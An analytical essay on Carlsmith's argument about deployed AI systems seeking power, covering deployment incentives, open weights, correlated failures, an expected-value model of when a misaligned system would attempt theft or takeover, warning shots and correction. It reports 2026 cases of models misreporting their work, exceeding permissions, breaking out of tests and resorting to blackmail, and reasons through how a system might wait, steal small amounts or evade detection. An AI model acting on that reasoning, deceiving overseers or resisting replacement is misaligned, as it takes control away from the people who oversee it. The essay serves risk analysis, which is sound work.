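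The limits of current models are not a good reason to give the fourth premise a low probability. The premise assumes that APS systems exist, so the weakness of systems that don't meet the definition is a reason to expect the danger later. Limited capability lowers the conditional probability only to the extent that APS systems might remain too weak to do a trillion dollars of damage until 2070. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that they will become strong enough can lower the premise's probability by at most a tenth for this reason.

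Over several decades, a limit would more likely come from defenses that improve as fast as the attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that methods for controlling AI agents can keep pace, given the right investment and policies. They also believe methods already known would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened because OpenAI had not put adequate protections in place.

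## Opportunity: deployment, access and exposure

The fourth premise is that deployed systems will be "exposed to inputs" on which they seek power. For this to cause serious harm, somebody has to deploy the system, and the system has to get access to something valuable, such as money, code, networks or infrastructure. Then circumstances have to arise in which taking more power would serve its objective. In the case of the grid controller, this means that a utility installs it, the operators let it work the switches instead of only recommending settings, and the engineers later try to replace it. People make choices at every stage, so even a capable system with bad motives may never get the chance to do much damage.

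### Why anyone would deploy a risky system

Carlsmith begins with reasons to think nobody would deploy misaligned AI systems. If robot makers couldn't stop their house-cleaning robots from killing cats, he expects they would have trouble selling the robots, so the robots wouldn't kill many cats. Safety failures are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost an estimated $20 billion directly, and airlines cancelled orders worth tens of billions more. A large enough AI failure could also hurt the developers themselves and their families. For these reasons, he doubts that companies and governments would let trillion-dollar mistakes happen.

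These incentives work best against systems that misbehave openly. Carlsmith is more worried about systems that prove very useful in testing and seem to behave well. Some developers may believe such a system is safe because the tests missed something or the system deceived them. Others may suspect a problem and deploy it anyway, perhaps because they expect to profit before anything goes wrong, or think that any power-seeking would be rare, small and easy to contain.

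Part of the cost would also fall on other people. Suppose a company worth $200 billion expects to earn $10 billion by releasing a system, and believes there is a 2% chance that the system will do $1 trillion of damage and bankrupt the company. The company's own expected loss is 2% of $200 billion, or $4 billion, so the release looks profitable. The total expected damage is $20 billion, twice what the company would earn.

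Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, but notes that emitters rarely suffer much from their own pollution, while a reckless AI developer might. That should make developers more careful than emitters. But any one release may add little to the total danger, and people have often risked their lives for power, glory or scientific discovery.

Competition can discourage caution. Safety work takes time that could go toward making a system more capable, so a developer that fears losing its lead may test less, and its rivals may then do the same. Carlsmith doesn't think this has to happen. Drug companies also gain a lot from being first, but regulation, legal liability and market forces seem to have kept them from abandoning safety. He leaves open whether AI will be more like medicine or carbon emissions.

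The number of developers matters even if most of them are careful. If ten developers could each release a dangerous system, and each independently has a 90% chance of not releasing it, the chance that none of them does is only 35%. The one that goes ahead will also tend to be the one that most underestimated the risk, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Developers that spend less on safety might also build more capable systems sooner. But Carlsmith notes that responsible developers may have more money and talent, which would make them more likely to have the most capable systems.

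Carlsmith illustrates the temptation with a thought experiment. Scientists breed chimpanzees that are much more intelligent than people, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, cure cancer and plan military campaigns. They don't care about helping people, and would seize power if that got them more food and entertainment. Carlsmith thinks it would become harder and harder not to use them. In a pandemic, people would want the chimpanzees' vaccine. A politician who refused their advice might lose to one who took it. As more people used the chimpanzees for more things, the chimpanzees would come across opportunities they never had in the laboratory.

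The example makes it easy to believe that people would use a system they knew to be dangerous, but it is less convincing about how much freedom they would give it. Scientists could take a vaccine design from an isolated system and test it without giving the system access to the outside world. Running a company or an election campaign requires dealing with the outside world, so people using a system for those tasks would face much more pressure to give it that access.

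### A developer that held back

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

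*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused training of its most advanced models the week before. It did so after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization.

This is good evidence for Carlsmith's doubt. OpenAI held back a more useful product that was nearly ready, even though it was releasing models at what Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, calls "breakneck speed". Governments can add to the pressure to hold models back. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have customers approved one at a time.

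But OpenAI's tests had caught the flaws in GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision shows that a developer may act on a problem it finds, though it offers little reassurance about a system that passes its tests. The delay was also short. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

OpenAI had also just released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, knowing that it had dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives it the company's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. The rating covers only the model's abilities, so this is not an example of a company releasing a system it knew to be misaligned. But it does show that a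 developer that trusts its safeguards may release a model even if it would be very dangerous if something went wrong.

OpenAI describes competition as an obstacle to caution. In November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. A summary of their post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports their argument that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals, and that OpenAI's own pause hurt its competitive position. A company has obvious reasons to want its rivals to slow down too, but the competitive pressure they describe is the same one Carlsmith predicted in 2021.

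### Models that anyone can download

One company's restraint matters less if other developers soon offer equally good models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, defines a model as open-weight if anyone can download and run its weights.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion weights, and on November 4 the company published the weights. Developers can run and modify the model without Moonshot's involvement, as ChinaTechNews explains in *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

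Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each open-weight model, he took its score on a common index at release and found the first public closed model to have scored as high. The lag is the time between the two dates.

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
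| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

By December 3 the best open model, still Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar average of about four months.

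If one company withholds a model and a rival releases one as good, anyone will probably be able to download a comparable model within about six months. People also use open models for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the best of them can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

Publishing a model's weights greatly increases the number of people who can decide whether to deploy it and how much access to give it. If one of Moonshot's open models turns out to be dangerous, Moonshot can't withdraw it the way OpenAI can withdraw a model whose weights it hasn't published, because other people have already downloaded copies. Publishing weights doesn't make a model misaligned, though, and much of the danger from open models is human misuse, which the fourth premise excludes.

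Developers of open models can be careful too. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The model's size also limits who can run it. Even at one byte per weight, it needs about three terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, although people can pay a hosting company to run it.

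### Use inside a laboratory

Carlsmith's definition of deployment requires a system to leave the laboratory. Read literally, this excludes a system that only its developer uses. But his argument concerns influence in the real world, and a model that writes its developer's software, manages the developer's servers or helps design the next model has a lot of it. It makes most sense to count such work as deployment. It also makes sense to exclude a model that people are only testing, unless it breaks out of the test, as several did in 2026.

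Developers use the word in much the same way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

A decision not to release a model offers limited reassurance, because the company can still use it internally. An internal system may also have access that customers could not give it, including access to the developer's computers and code, and perhaps to the weights of other models. A system unknown to the public could therefore make the fourth premise true.

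### Getting access

A system's options are what it could do if it tried, and its incentives determine which of those options are worth taking. Carlsmith explains the difference with a contractor named Bob, who only wants money for himself. Bob's employer pays him for his work but limits his options by not giving him access to the company's bank account. The law gives him a reason not to steal even if he finds a way in. Bob can therefore be a good contractor without caring about the company.

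The arrangement depends on the limits of Bob's abilities. If he were a better hacker, he might be able to get into the account without anyone knowing. If he were better at avoiding detection, the law would deter him less. Methods of controlling AI systems through their circumstances therefore have to improve as the systems become more capable. Carlsmith suggests that other AI systems could help, including ones too limited to make dangerous plans of their own.

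A very capable system might take access that nobody gave it. But people will also give it a lot of access voluntarily, because a system without any isn't much use. Suppose a company uses an APS system to make 1,000 payments a day. If checking a payment takes three minutes, checking them all takes 50 hours of staff time a day. So the company checks only the 20 payments above $10,000, which takes one hour. The system can now make 980 unchecked payments a day, worth up to $9.8 million in total. A cap on payments to new suppliers would remove most of that opportunity, but it would delay some legitimate orders.

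The company is unlikely to do all this on the first day. It will probably start by having the system prepare payments for approval, and drop the checks after some months without problems. Carlsmith notes that deployment is often gradual, with many separate decisions each giving a system a little more influence. If a system seeks power only in a rare circumstance, a long period of good behavior gives people a reason to trust it with more. By the time the circumstance arises, the system may control far more than it did during testing.

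### Meeting the wrong circumstances

Carlsmith thinks developers will find it very hard to test a system in the same kinds of situations it will face in use. The world changes, partly because of what the system itself does, and the system may learn new skills while in use. If the system can tell when it has real influence, that is another difference from testing that developers can't easily remove.

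A widely deployed system can encounter situations that were too rare to appear in testing. Suppose that one task in ten million would lead a system to seek power. A developer that tests it on a million tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no power-seeking. If customers then give the system 100 million tasks a day, about ten of them will lead it to seek power.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends partly on how many of these situations a system encounters and what it can access in them. Ten attempts a day by systems that can only draft emails might do almost no harm, while a single attempt by a system controlling a national power grid could do enough harm to satisfy the premise.

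### One failure or a hundred at once

Suppose 100 deployers each release one system, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that no system fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Each deployer could still truthfully say that its own system was 99% safe. To bring the chance of at least one failure down to 1%, each system's risk would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

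Now suppose all 100 deployers use the same model, and whatever makes one copy fail makes all of them fail. The chance of any failure is then only 1%, but if one copy fails, all 100 fail at once. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

The fourth premise concerns the combined damage from all systems, so the chance of reaching a trillion dollars can depend heavily on whether failures are independent or shared. The table shows this for three examples in which each system still has a 1% chance of failure.

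| Number of systems | Damage from each failure | Chance of passing $1 trillion if failures are independent | Chance if all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20 billion | Almost zero | 1% |
| 100 | $1.5 trillion | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | $1.2 billion | Almost 100% | 1% |

In the first example, it would take more than 50 failures to pass the threshold, which is extremely unlikely if they are independent, but a shared failure would do $2 trillion of damage. In the second, a single failure is enough, so it is much safer if the systems all fail together or not at all. In the third, if failures are independent, there will be about 1,000 small ones, costing around $1.2 trillion in total. If all 100,000 systems failed together, the damage would be $120 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. Real losses at that scale wouldn't simply add up, but a disaster anywhere near that size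 would be much more likely to lead to the permanent loss of human power described in the fifth premise.

Real deployments will fall between these extremes. Carlsmith expects the safety of different systems to be somewhat correlated, because if alignment is hard for one developer, it will probably be hard for others. Popular models increase the correlation. If thousands of companies run Kimi K3.1 Pro, their systems all have its flaws, just as millions of Windows computers received the same faulty CrowdStrike update.

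But identical copies won't necessarily fail at the same moment. If a grid controller seeks power only during a certain kind of storm, copies in different countries will face such storms in different years. A trigger that reaches every copy on the same day, such as a software update or a piece of news, would be more dangerous. One failure could also set off others. Carlsmith imagines systems that behave well for years because an attempt at power isn't worth the risk, until damage done by other misaligned systems makes it worthwhile.

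Using many different models would make it less likely that they all fail at once, but more likely that at least one fails. This would help prevent the largest disasters, but might do little to keep total losses below a trillion dollars, because the premise concerns the combined damage from all failures until 2070.

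## How a system would weigh a large attempt

A practically PS-misaligned system will, by definition, seek some power at some point after deployment. How much power it tries to gain depends on how the possible attempts compare with carrying on as before. A grid controller might have a flawed objective and the skill and access to lock out its engineers, but still hold back because it would lose control of the grid if the attempt failed.

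Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, set out what has to be true before such an attempt makes sense for the system. He mostly discusses attempts to take over the world, but says the same analysis applies to milder ones, such as resisting shutdown. He developed the framework further in a February 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*

### What has to be in place

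The system must be able to make plans, it must be acting on a plan at the time, and its search must include plans for gaining power. It must also stick to its plan long enough to carry it out.

The system also has to care at least a little about some outcome in the world, because power is useful for bringing about outcomes. That outcome has to be far enough ahead that the system has time to gain power and use it. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of these conditions. He expects developers to build systems that meet the rest, or come close, because people want AI that can run a company or carry out an experiment.

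Finally, the best plan for gaining power must look better to the system than the best plan that doesn't involve seeking power. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could try to steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system.

| What matters | In the employee's case |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the alternative | How much she likes her job and salary |
| Chance of success | About 50%, by her own estimate |
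| Ambition | How much she wants $10 million if she must live abroad under a false name |
| Inhibition | How much she minds lying and stealing |
| Aversion to failure | How much she wants to avoid getting caught |

How useful $10 million would be to her affects only one row of the table. Someone who knew only that she could use the money would have little idea whether she would steal it.

### A simple decision rule

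The following rule is an illustration and does not come from Carlsmith. Let S be the value to the system of a successful attempt, F the value of a failed one, and C the value of continuing to cooperate. S already takes account of anything the system dislikes about the steps to success. If the chance of success is *p*, the attempt has an expected value of *p*S + (1 − *p*)F. This is greater than C when:

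*p* > (C − F) / (S − F)

In these three cases, failure is worth nothing to the system.

| System | S | C | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, and doing fairly well by cooperating | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Ambitious, and getting little from cooperating | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Modest, and already getting nearly all it wants | 62 | 60 | About 97% |

The two ambitious systems would gain the same power and value it equally, but one would accept much worse odds because it has less to lose. The modest system would need to be nearly certain of success, because succeeding would add little to what it already has.

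Modest goals provide this protection only if cooperation satisfies them. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of a system that wants to make at least one paperclip but can't make any while people control it. Its goal is very modest, but cooperating does nothing to achieve it, so almost any chance of escape would be worth taking.

The same thing happens when a system expects its developer to replace it regardless of how it behaves. C is then no higher than F, and the required chance of success falls to zero. Anthropic's blackmail experiment put models in roughly this position. Making failure worse raises the required chance. If F were −100 instead of 0, the ambitious system with little to lose would need a 55% chance of success instead of 10%.

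### The assumption of an easy takeover

Carlsmith's main claim is that the classic arguments for AI risk, especially those of Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, assume a system that could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Much of the calculation is then unnecessary. Success is almost certain, so the consequences of failure hardly matter, and the system can probably find a route that involves nothing it refuses to do. It only has to see some benefit in taking over, and a 99.9% chance of success would be enough even for the modest system in the table.

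Bostrom imagines an AI system that takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made its one paperclip. Carlsmith replies that this plan looks much worse if it carries even a 1% risk that someone will shut the system down and destroy the paperclip. If the paperclip is worth 100 and all the extra checking adds 0.1, the system would need about a 99.9% chance of success to justify the attempt.

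An easy victory might not be attractive either, depending on what is left to rule. Carlsmith points out that someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom might not want it if getting it meant destroying it with nuclear weapons.

In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith calls it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system would have an overwhelming advantage if AI progressed extremely quickly. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because somewhat weaker AI systems would already have changed the world by then, partly by strengthening its defenses. If takeover is not easy, predicting that a system will attempt it requires details about its goals and options that the classic arguments tend to skip.

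This matters less for the fourth premise than for the fifth, because how easy an attempt is depends on its size. A system with no chance of taking over the world might find it very easy to steal computing time from a careless company. It would run little risk and have many companies to choose from, so the classic argument could apply to the theft even though it doesn't apply to a takeover.

### What cooperation is worth

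Commenters on Carlsmith's 2024 post disagreed widely about C. One quoted Matthew Barnett, a critic of takeover arguments, who says that a misaligned AI could get very rich by working within a system of trade and law, and might prefer this even if it could take over. Another added that taking over by force means fighting everyone who stands to lose, including other AI systems.

A third commenter put the value of the peaceful option very close to zero, because they expected almost no overlap between a misaligned system's values and people's, and doubted that people could credibly promise it a share of the future. The chance of success a system would require before making an attempt could be close to 100% if Barnett is right, or close to zero if this commenter is. Barnett's peaceful option also depends on people's choices, since AI systems currently have no legal right to keep what they earn.

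Developers might raise C by paying AI systems to cooperate. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) explains why this would be too expensive for a risk-neutral system, one that values a 50% chance of some amount as much as half that amount for certain. If such a system thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe.

Forethought, a research organization, therefore proposes training AI systems so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the one before. Its main example is a system that values wealth of *w* dollars as follows:

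u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

The value rises from 0 toward a limit of 1 and reaches one half when the system has about $69. Suppose this system estimates a 50% chance that a takeover would succeed and a 51% chance that people would honor an offer of payment. It would then cooperate for an offer of about $394, or about 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments at 10% a year.

Anna Salamon's earlier talk, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, described an AI system choosing between an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a reward for cooperating. Forethought acknowledges that such a deal fails once a system thinks a successful takeover is more likely than payment. Payments might therefore restrain systems of intermediate strength, but not the overwhelmingly powerful ones in the classic arguments.

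### Small thefts and large bids

A system choosing among several attempts would pick the one with the highest expected value, which may not be the one with the largest payoff. Suppose cooperation is worth 60 to it and failure is worth 0. A small theft would bring its total to 63 and has a 98% chance of success, so its expected value is about 61.7. Seizing a payment network would be worth 100 but has only a 50% chance of success, so its expected value is 50. The system would choose the theft unless its chance of seizing the network exceeded about 62%.

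Making a system more averse to risk can lead it to choose a small theft that is likely to succeed over a larger but less certain reward for cooperating. Forethought describes a choice between a 51% chance of receiving $394 for cooperating and a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10. The system in its main example, which has a risk-aversion parameter of 0.01, would cooperate. It would steal the $10 if that parameter were a little more than seven times as large.

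The analysis therefore gives more reason to doubt a sudden grab for control than the fourth premise. A cautious system might never make a large attempt but still steal whenever it was safe to do so, and the premise concerns the total damage from all such thefts. Small thefts might also raise the chance of a larger attempt, because the system could use stolen money to buy computing power. Carlsmith notes that a takeover could begin with systems that only want somewhat more freedom or resources.

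### Short-term goals

A goal's time horizon is how far into the future its target outcomes lie, but METR uses the same phrase to mean the length of task a model can complete.

Carlsmith gives the example of a system that wants gold coins over the next six months but could not escape or take over for at least a year. Either would come too late to serve its goal.

A system might also care about the future but value it less than the present. Suppose it values each month at 80% of the one before. A takeover worth 100 that takes a year to complete is then worth about 7 at the start. If cooperation were worth 10, the system would do better to cooperate, even if the takeover were certain to succeed. At 99% a month, the same takeover would be worth about 89. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a more general model,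 in which short-sighted agents do not confront people even when they face a considerable risk of shutdown.

Short horizons limit damage. They make it pointless to build up power slowly, and Carlsmith suggests that a system with short-term goals is more likely to give up power it no longer needs. But he warns that an extremely capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time. Short horizons also wouldn't prevent many quick thefts.

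People will also want some systems to have longer-term goals. Carlsmith's examples are helping a company grow over five years and managing a retirement portfolio. He thinks many useful tasks are much shorter, and sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the unlimited future. Five years would still be enough time for many of the attempts that could satisfy the fourth premise.

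### Waiting for better odds

A patient system can also choose when to act. Suppose a successful attempt is worth 100, cooperation 10 and failure 0. The system has a 30% chance of success now, which is above the 10% it needs. But it expects its chance to reach 60% in a year, and sees a 20% risk that its developer will retrain or replace it before then, leaving it with nothing. Acting now has an expected value of 30, while waiting has an expected value of 48, even without counting what it gains from cooperating in the meantime. If that risk were above 50%, it would do better to act now.

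Developers currently replace their models often, which makes waiting less attractive. Carlsmith gives other reasons why a system might not benefit from waiting. Continued training might change its goals even if it behaves well. By the time a takeover is possible, many AI systems with different goals might be competing for power, and a system that waited might get little or nothing. On the other hand, a system that expects to be replaced might help its successor escape, if it thinks the successor will have similar goals or will return the favor.

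Carlsmith put the chance of one form of this patience at about 25%, in which an AI system performs well in training largely to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. His estimate is for a system that plans somewhat better than humans, understands its own situation, and has been through standard training on long, realistic tasks.

Years without a serious attempt are therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a widely used system would seize power if it could. If such a system would act rashly, with only a 10% chance of going five years without a serious attempt, five years without one should lower the estimate to about 2%. If it would wait for a good opportunity, with a 90% chance of going that long without an attempt, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

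### Actions a system refuses

An inhibition is a reluctance to take a step toward power for reasons other than doubt that the plan will work. A strict inhibition rules out any plan that includes the step, whatever the payoff. Carlsmith compares this to a person who would like to have the money in a bank but won't steal it. *Formal Analysis* gets much the same effect by giving an agent a large penalty for any confrontation, so that cooperating always has the higher expected value.

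A weaker inhibition makes the attempt less attractive. The ambitious system gets 60 from cooperating and would get 100 from success. If its aversion to the necessary lies takes 20 off the value of success, it needs a 75% chance of success, instead of 60%, for the attempt to match cooperating. If the lies take off 40 or more, the attempt can never be worth more than cooperating.

The usual worry about strict inhibitions is that a clever system will find a way around them. It might deceive people in ways it doesn't quite consider lying. Carlsmith also mentions a system that refuses to kill but is willing to design another system that will.

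Carlsmith thinks inhibitions could work much better on systems with only a few routes to power. If a system could take over only by hacking data centers or lying to people, a fairly crude aversion to hacking and lying might be enough to stop it. This is encouraging for preventing large seizures of power, which may have few workable routes, but there are more ways to commit small thefts. A system that would never break into a bank might still spend its employer's money on extra servers for itself and not classify this as stealing.

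### The criticism of the 2021 report

A commenter on Carlsmith's post complained that the 2021 report did not appear to discuss whether a misaligned system would find a takeover worthwhile. The commenter said others had made this argument first, and quoted Gallow, Thorstad and Barnett.

Carlsmith replied that this was not quite right. The report discusses how to control a system's options and incentives, and why short-term goals give it less reason to seek power. It also says that less capable systems have more reason to cooperate, because they would find power harder to get, keep and use. But he agreed that its treatment of instrumental convergence was one of its weakest parts. He said that one has to consider a system's objectives, abilities and circumstances together to predict what it will do in the situations it actually meets. He described the part of the report that tries to do this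 as more a catalog of difficulties than a direct argument.

The commenter then withdrew the criticism and apologized for mischaracterizing the report. The apology was fair, since the report does discuss the downsides of an attempt, but the gap Carlsmith conceded remains. He wrote that he did not think there was "a very clean argument for expecting problematic power-seeking" from systems that could not take over easily. Concern increases as takeover gets easier, but the argument does not show at what point a system would attempt it.

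*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) grants that we should not expect a misaligned system to try to disempower humanity if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, but concludes that the risk of catastrophe is still unacceptably high.

### Whether current models decide this way

The decision rule assumes a system that compares expected values, and some recent models do this when researchers offer them bets. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a fixed number of tokens, and looked for the fixed number at which each model stopped choosing the gamble. A risk-neutral model should switch at about 10. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 on average, which is risk-averse, while GPT-5.6 met the researchers' criterion for perfect risk neutrality.

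The newer models often treated realistic choices as arithmetic problems too. GPT-5.6 Sol was surprisingly insensitive to legal and moral constraints in the scenarios. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and responded more to the context, though its answers varied more when the researchers repeated or reworded a question. Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose at all. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that more capable models are not necessarily risk-neutral.

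Comparing expected values is also the textbook way to answer a question about a bet, so a model might do it without caring about the prize. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that these choices may not predict how a model acts as an agent. They tested only even odds, but a bid for power might offer a small chance of an enormous gain.

Training can change such choices. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose a safe option labeled "Cooperate" only 2.45% of the time when the stakes were astronomically high. After training on low-stakes gambles with the simplest method, it chose the safe option about 65% of the time at those astronomical stakes. But a model that still gambles about a third of the time would not be safe to rely on.

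The break-ins of 2026 look less like calculation. Mythos 5 did not become more careful when it had stronger evidence that its target was real, although it should have if it was weighing the harm or the risk of getting caught. But Anthropic's research model did quit once an instruction permitted it to, as the rule would predict if the instruction made quitting more attractive. The model may also just have been following the instruction.

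Current models therefore seem to compare costs and benefits in some situations and to carry on with a task out of habit in others. A system acting out of habit would respond less to threats and payments, but it would also be less likely to wait for a good opportunity. If more capable models compare costs and benefits more consistently, they should make fewer hopeless attempts, and the attempts they do make should be more likely to succeed.

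## Warning shots and correction before the damage mounts

A failed attempt to gain power can protect people from later attempts if they notice it and respond well. The fourth premise could therefore be false even if people deploy misaligned systems that seek power. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice what a system is doing and stop it from gaining or keeping the power it seeks. He calls an early case of this, in a comparatively weak system, a warning shot.

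Even partial correction can keep the total below a trillion dollars, but it has to come early. Suppose losses from misaligned systems are $10 billion in 2027 and grow by half every year. The total passes a trillion dollars in 2036. If companies and governments hold losses at the 2029 level of $22.5 billion a year, the total doesn't reach a trillion until 2072, after the premise's deadline. If they hold losses at the 2033 level instead, it gets there in 2039, only three years later than if they had done nothing.

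### How early failures could prevent larger ones

Carlsmith expects warning shots because weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at predicting when someone will stop them. They should therefore misbehave more often in places where people can catch them. Researchers will also try to provoke power-seeking in closed environments. If a system lies to people, breaks out of a test or takes computing power without permission, its behavior is evidence about the methods that produced it, and probably about other systems built the same way. He would rather have this evidence early, when failures are easier to control and researchers have more time to find the cause.

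Some errors, such as false statements from GPT-3 (an OpenAI language model released in 2020), don't count as warnings in his view. The most worrying behavior is acting well in tests while planning to seek power after release. A system can't do this unless it understands itself, its trainers and the difference between testing and use, so warnings about this behavior can't come very early.

A serious incident could also change the conditions the next system faces, through what Carlsmith calls corrective feedback loops. Companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or sign agreements. He thinks a frightening enough failure could even lead to global bans on some automated systems, though such bans would seem impossible in calmer times.

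He gives several precedents. Nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to use much less nuclear power, which he thinks may have done more harm than good. In 1950 he would have predicted that more countries would have nuclear weapons by 2021, and that the weapons would have been used more, than turned out to be the case. Scientists don't clone humans, mainly for ethical reasons. The cloning example is the least reassuring for AI, because giving up cloning cost almost nobody any money, while under the second premise people badly want APS systems.

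### Why warnings might not be enough

Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if AI progress is gradual and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then presumably stop building systems that fail in horrible and confusing ways. Carlsmith quotes this argument and thinks it is too optimistic to rely on.

People can know about a problem without knowing how to solve it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. If trainers penalize a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. It could even learn from the penalties which lies those are.

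More capable systems should also give fewer warnings whether or not they are safer, because they can better predict which attempts people will catch. Suppose developers record 100 incidents one year and 10 the next. If they caught half of attempts in the first year but only a twentieth in the second, there were 200 attempts both times. The developers might conclude from the drop in incidents that the earlier systems had failed because they were stupid and that the problem was going away. Carlsmith adds that there may be hardly any period of clumsy attempts, because a system may understand why it should avoid getting caught almost as soon as it understands why power is useful.

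Some developers may also carry on regardless, because they think the risk is lower than others do or are more willing to take it. Carlsmith finds it plausible that at some point nearly every careful developer will know that existing agents would seek power in some realistic circumstances, but that people will use those agents anyway. People who try to defend themselves with safer but weaker systems would then be at a disadvantage.

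Carlsmith compares the situation to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, national leaders began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. The problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He acknowledges that harm from AI might be quicker, more direct, and easier to trace to whoever caused it.

An anonymous reviewer of the report, a software engineer on an AI research team, objected that far more people and companies can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. This is a good point about building them. If each developer has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them hold back is 35% with ten developers, as in the earlier example, but 73% with three. A few companies can also negotiate more easily than billions of emitters. But many more people can use an APS system than can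 build one, especially if its developer publishes the weights. One reckless developer could also do enormous damage, while one emitter hardly affects the climate.

The response also has to keep up with the technology. Carlsmith's main worry about corrective feedback loops is that AI might improve very quickly, perhaps because AI systems do much of the research. People would then have less experience of small failures before they faced large ones, and the same lead in time would become a larger lead in ability. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every year, a developer six months ahead has a system that can handle tasks 1.4 times as long as its rivals' can. At METR's latest estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months, the same lead means tasks 3.2 times as long.

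### Rivals, defenders and computing power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, thought correction would be much easier than Carlsmith's report suggests. In his summer 2021 answers to Open Philanthropy's reviewer questions, he describes human society as a collection of depraved agents that keep each other in check. He writes that China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second largest military, and is probably seeking power, but that competition restrains it. A misaligned AI system would face rivals too, he argues, including many other AI systems that people could use to block its hacking or order to fight it.

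Aschenbrenner relies heavily on control of computing power, which governments can restrict by physical force. If a system began to cause havoc, the US Navy could intercept chip shipments, and missiles could destroy data centers. He also thinks society is usually too cautious about new technology, and cites the suspension of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects. He can imagine a frightening warning shot leading to a moratorium on the dangerous systems, while people use more limited ones to work on alignment.

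Carlsmith replies that competition between AI systems protects people only if people, with the tools they can control, can still compete. He imagines several very powerful systems that each try to maximize clicks on a different website. They might hold each other in check, but humans could still lose all their influence. Chimpanzees are in that position now, even though no single human rules the world.

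Carlsmith sees two ways for people to stay competitive with misaligned systems. They could learn to build aligned systems that are about as capable, which would be ideal but may be too hard. Otherwise they would have to rely on other advantages, such as good cybersecurity, simpler AI tools, existing armies and control of chips. He expects these to be a temporary fix at best if AI keeps improving. He also doubts that people could safely set one misaligned system against another, because they would have to control the system they were using and would be tempted to give it more freedom and resources so that it would win.

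Control of computing power has similar limits. Training an AI system takes much more computing power than running it, so a trained system might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's chips. It could rent them, hack into them or persuade somebody to provide them. Officials who could cut off its supply might not be sure that anything was wrong, or might decide that the losses from doing so would be too great.

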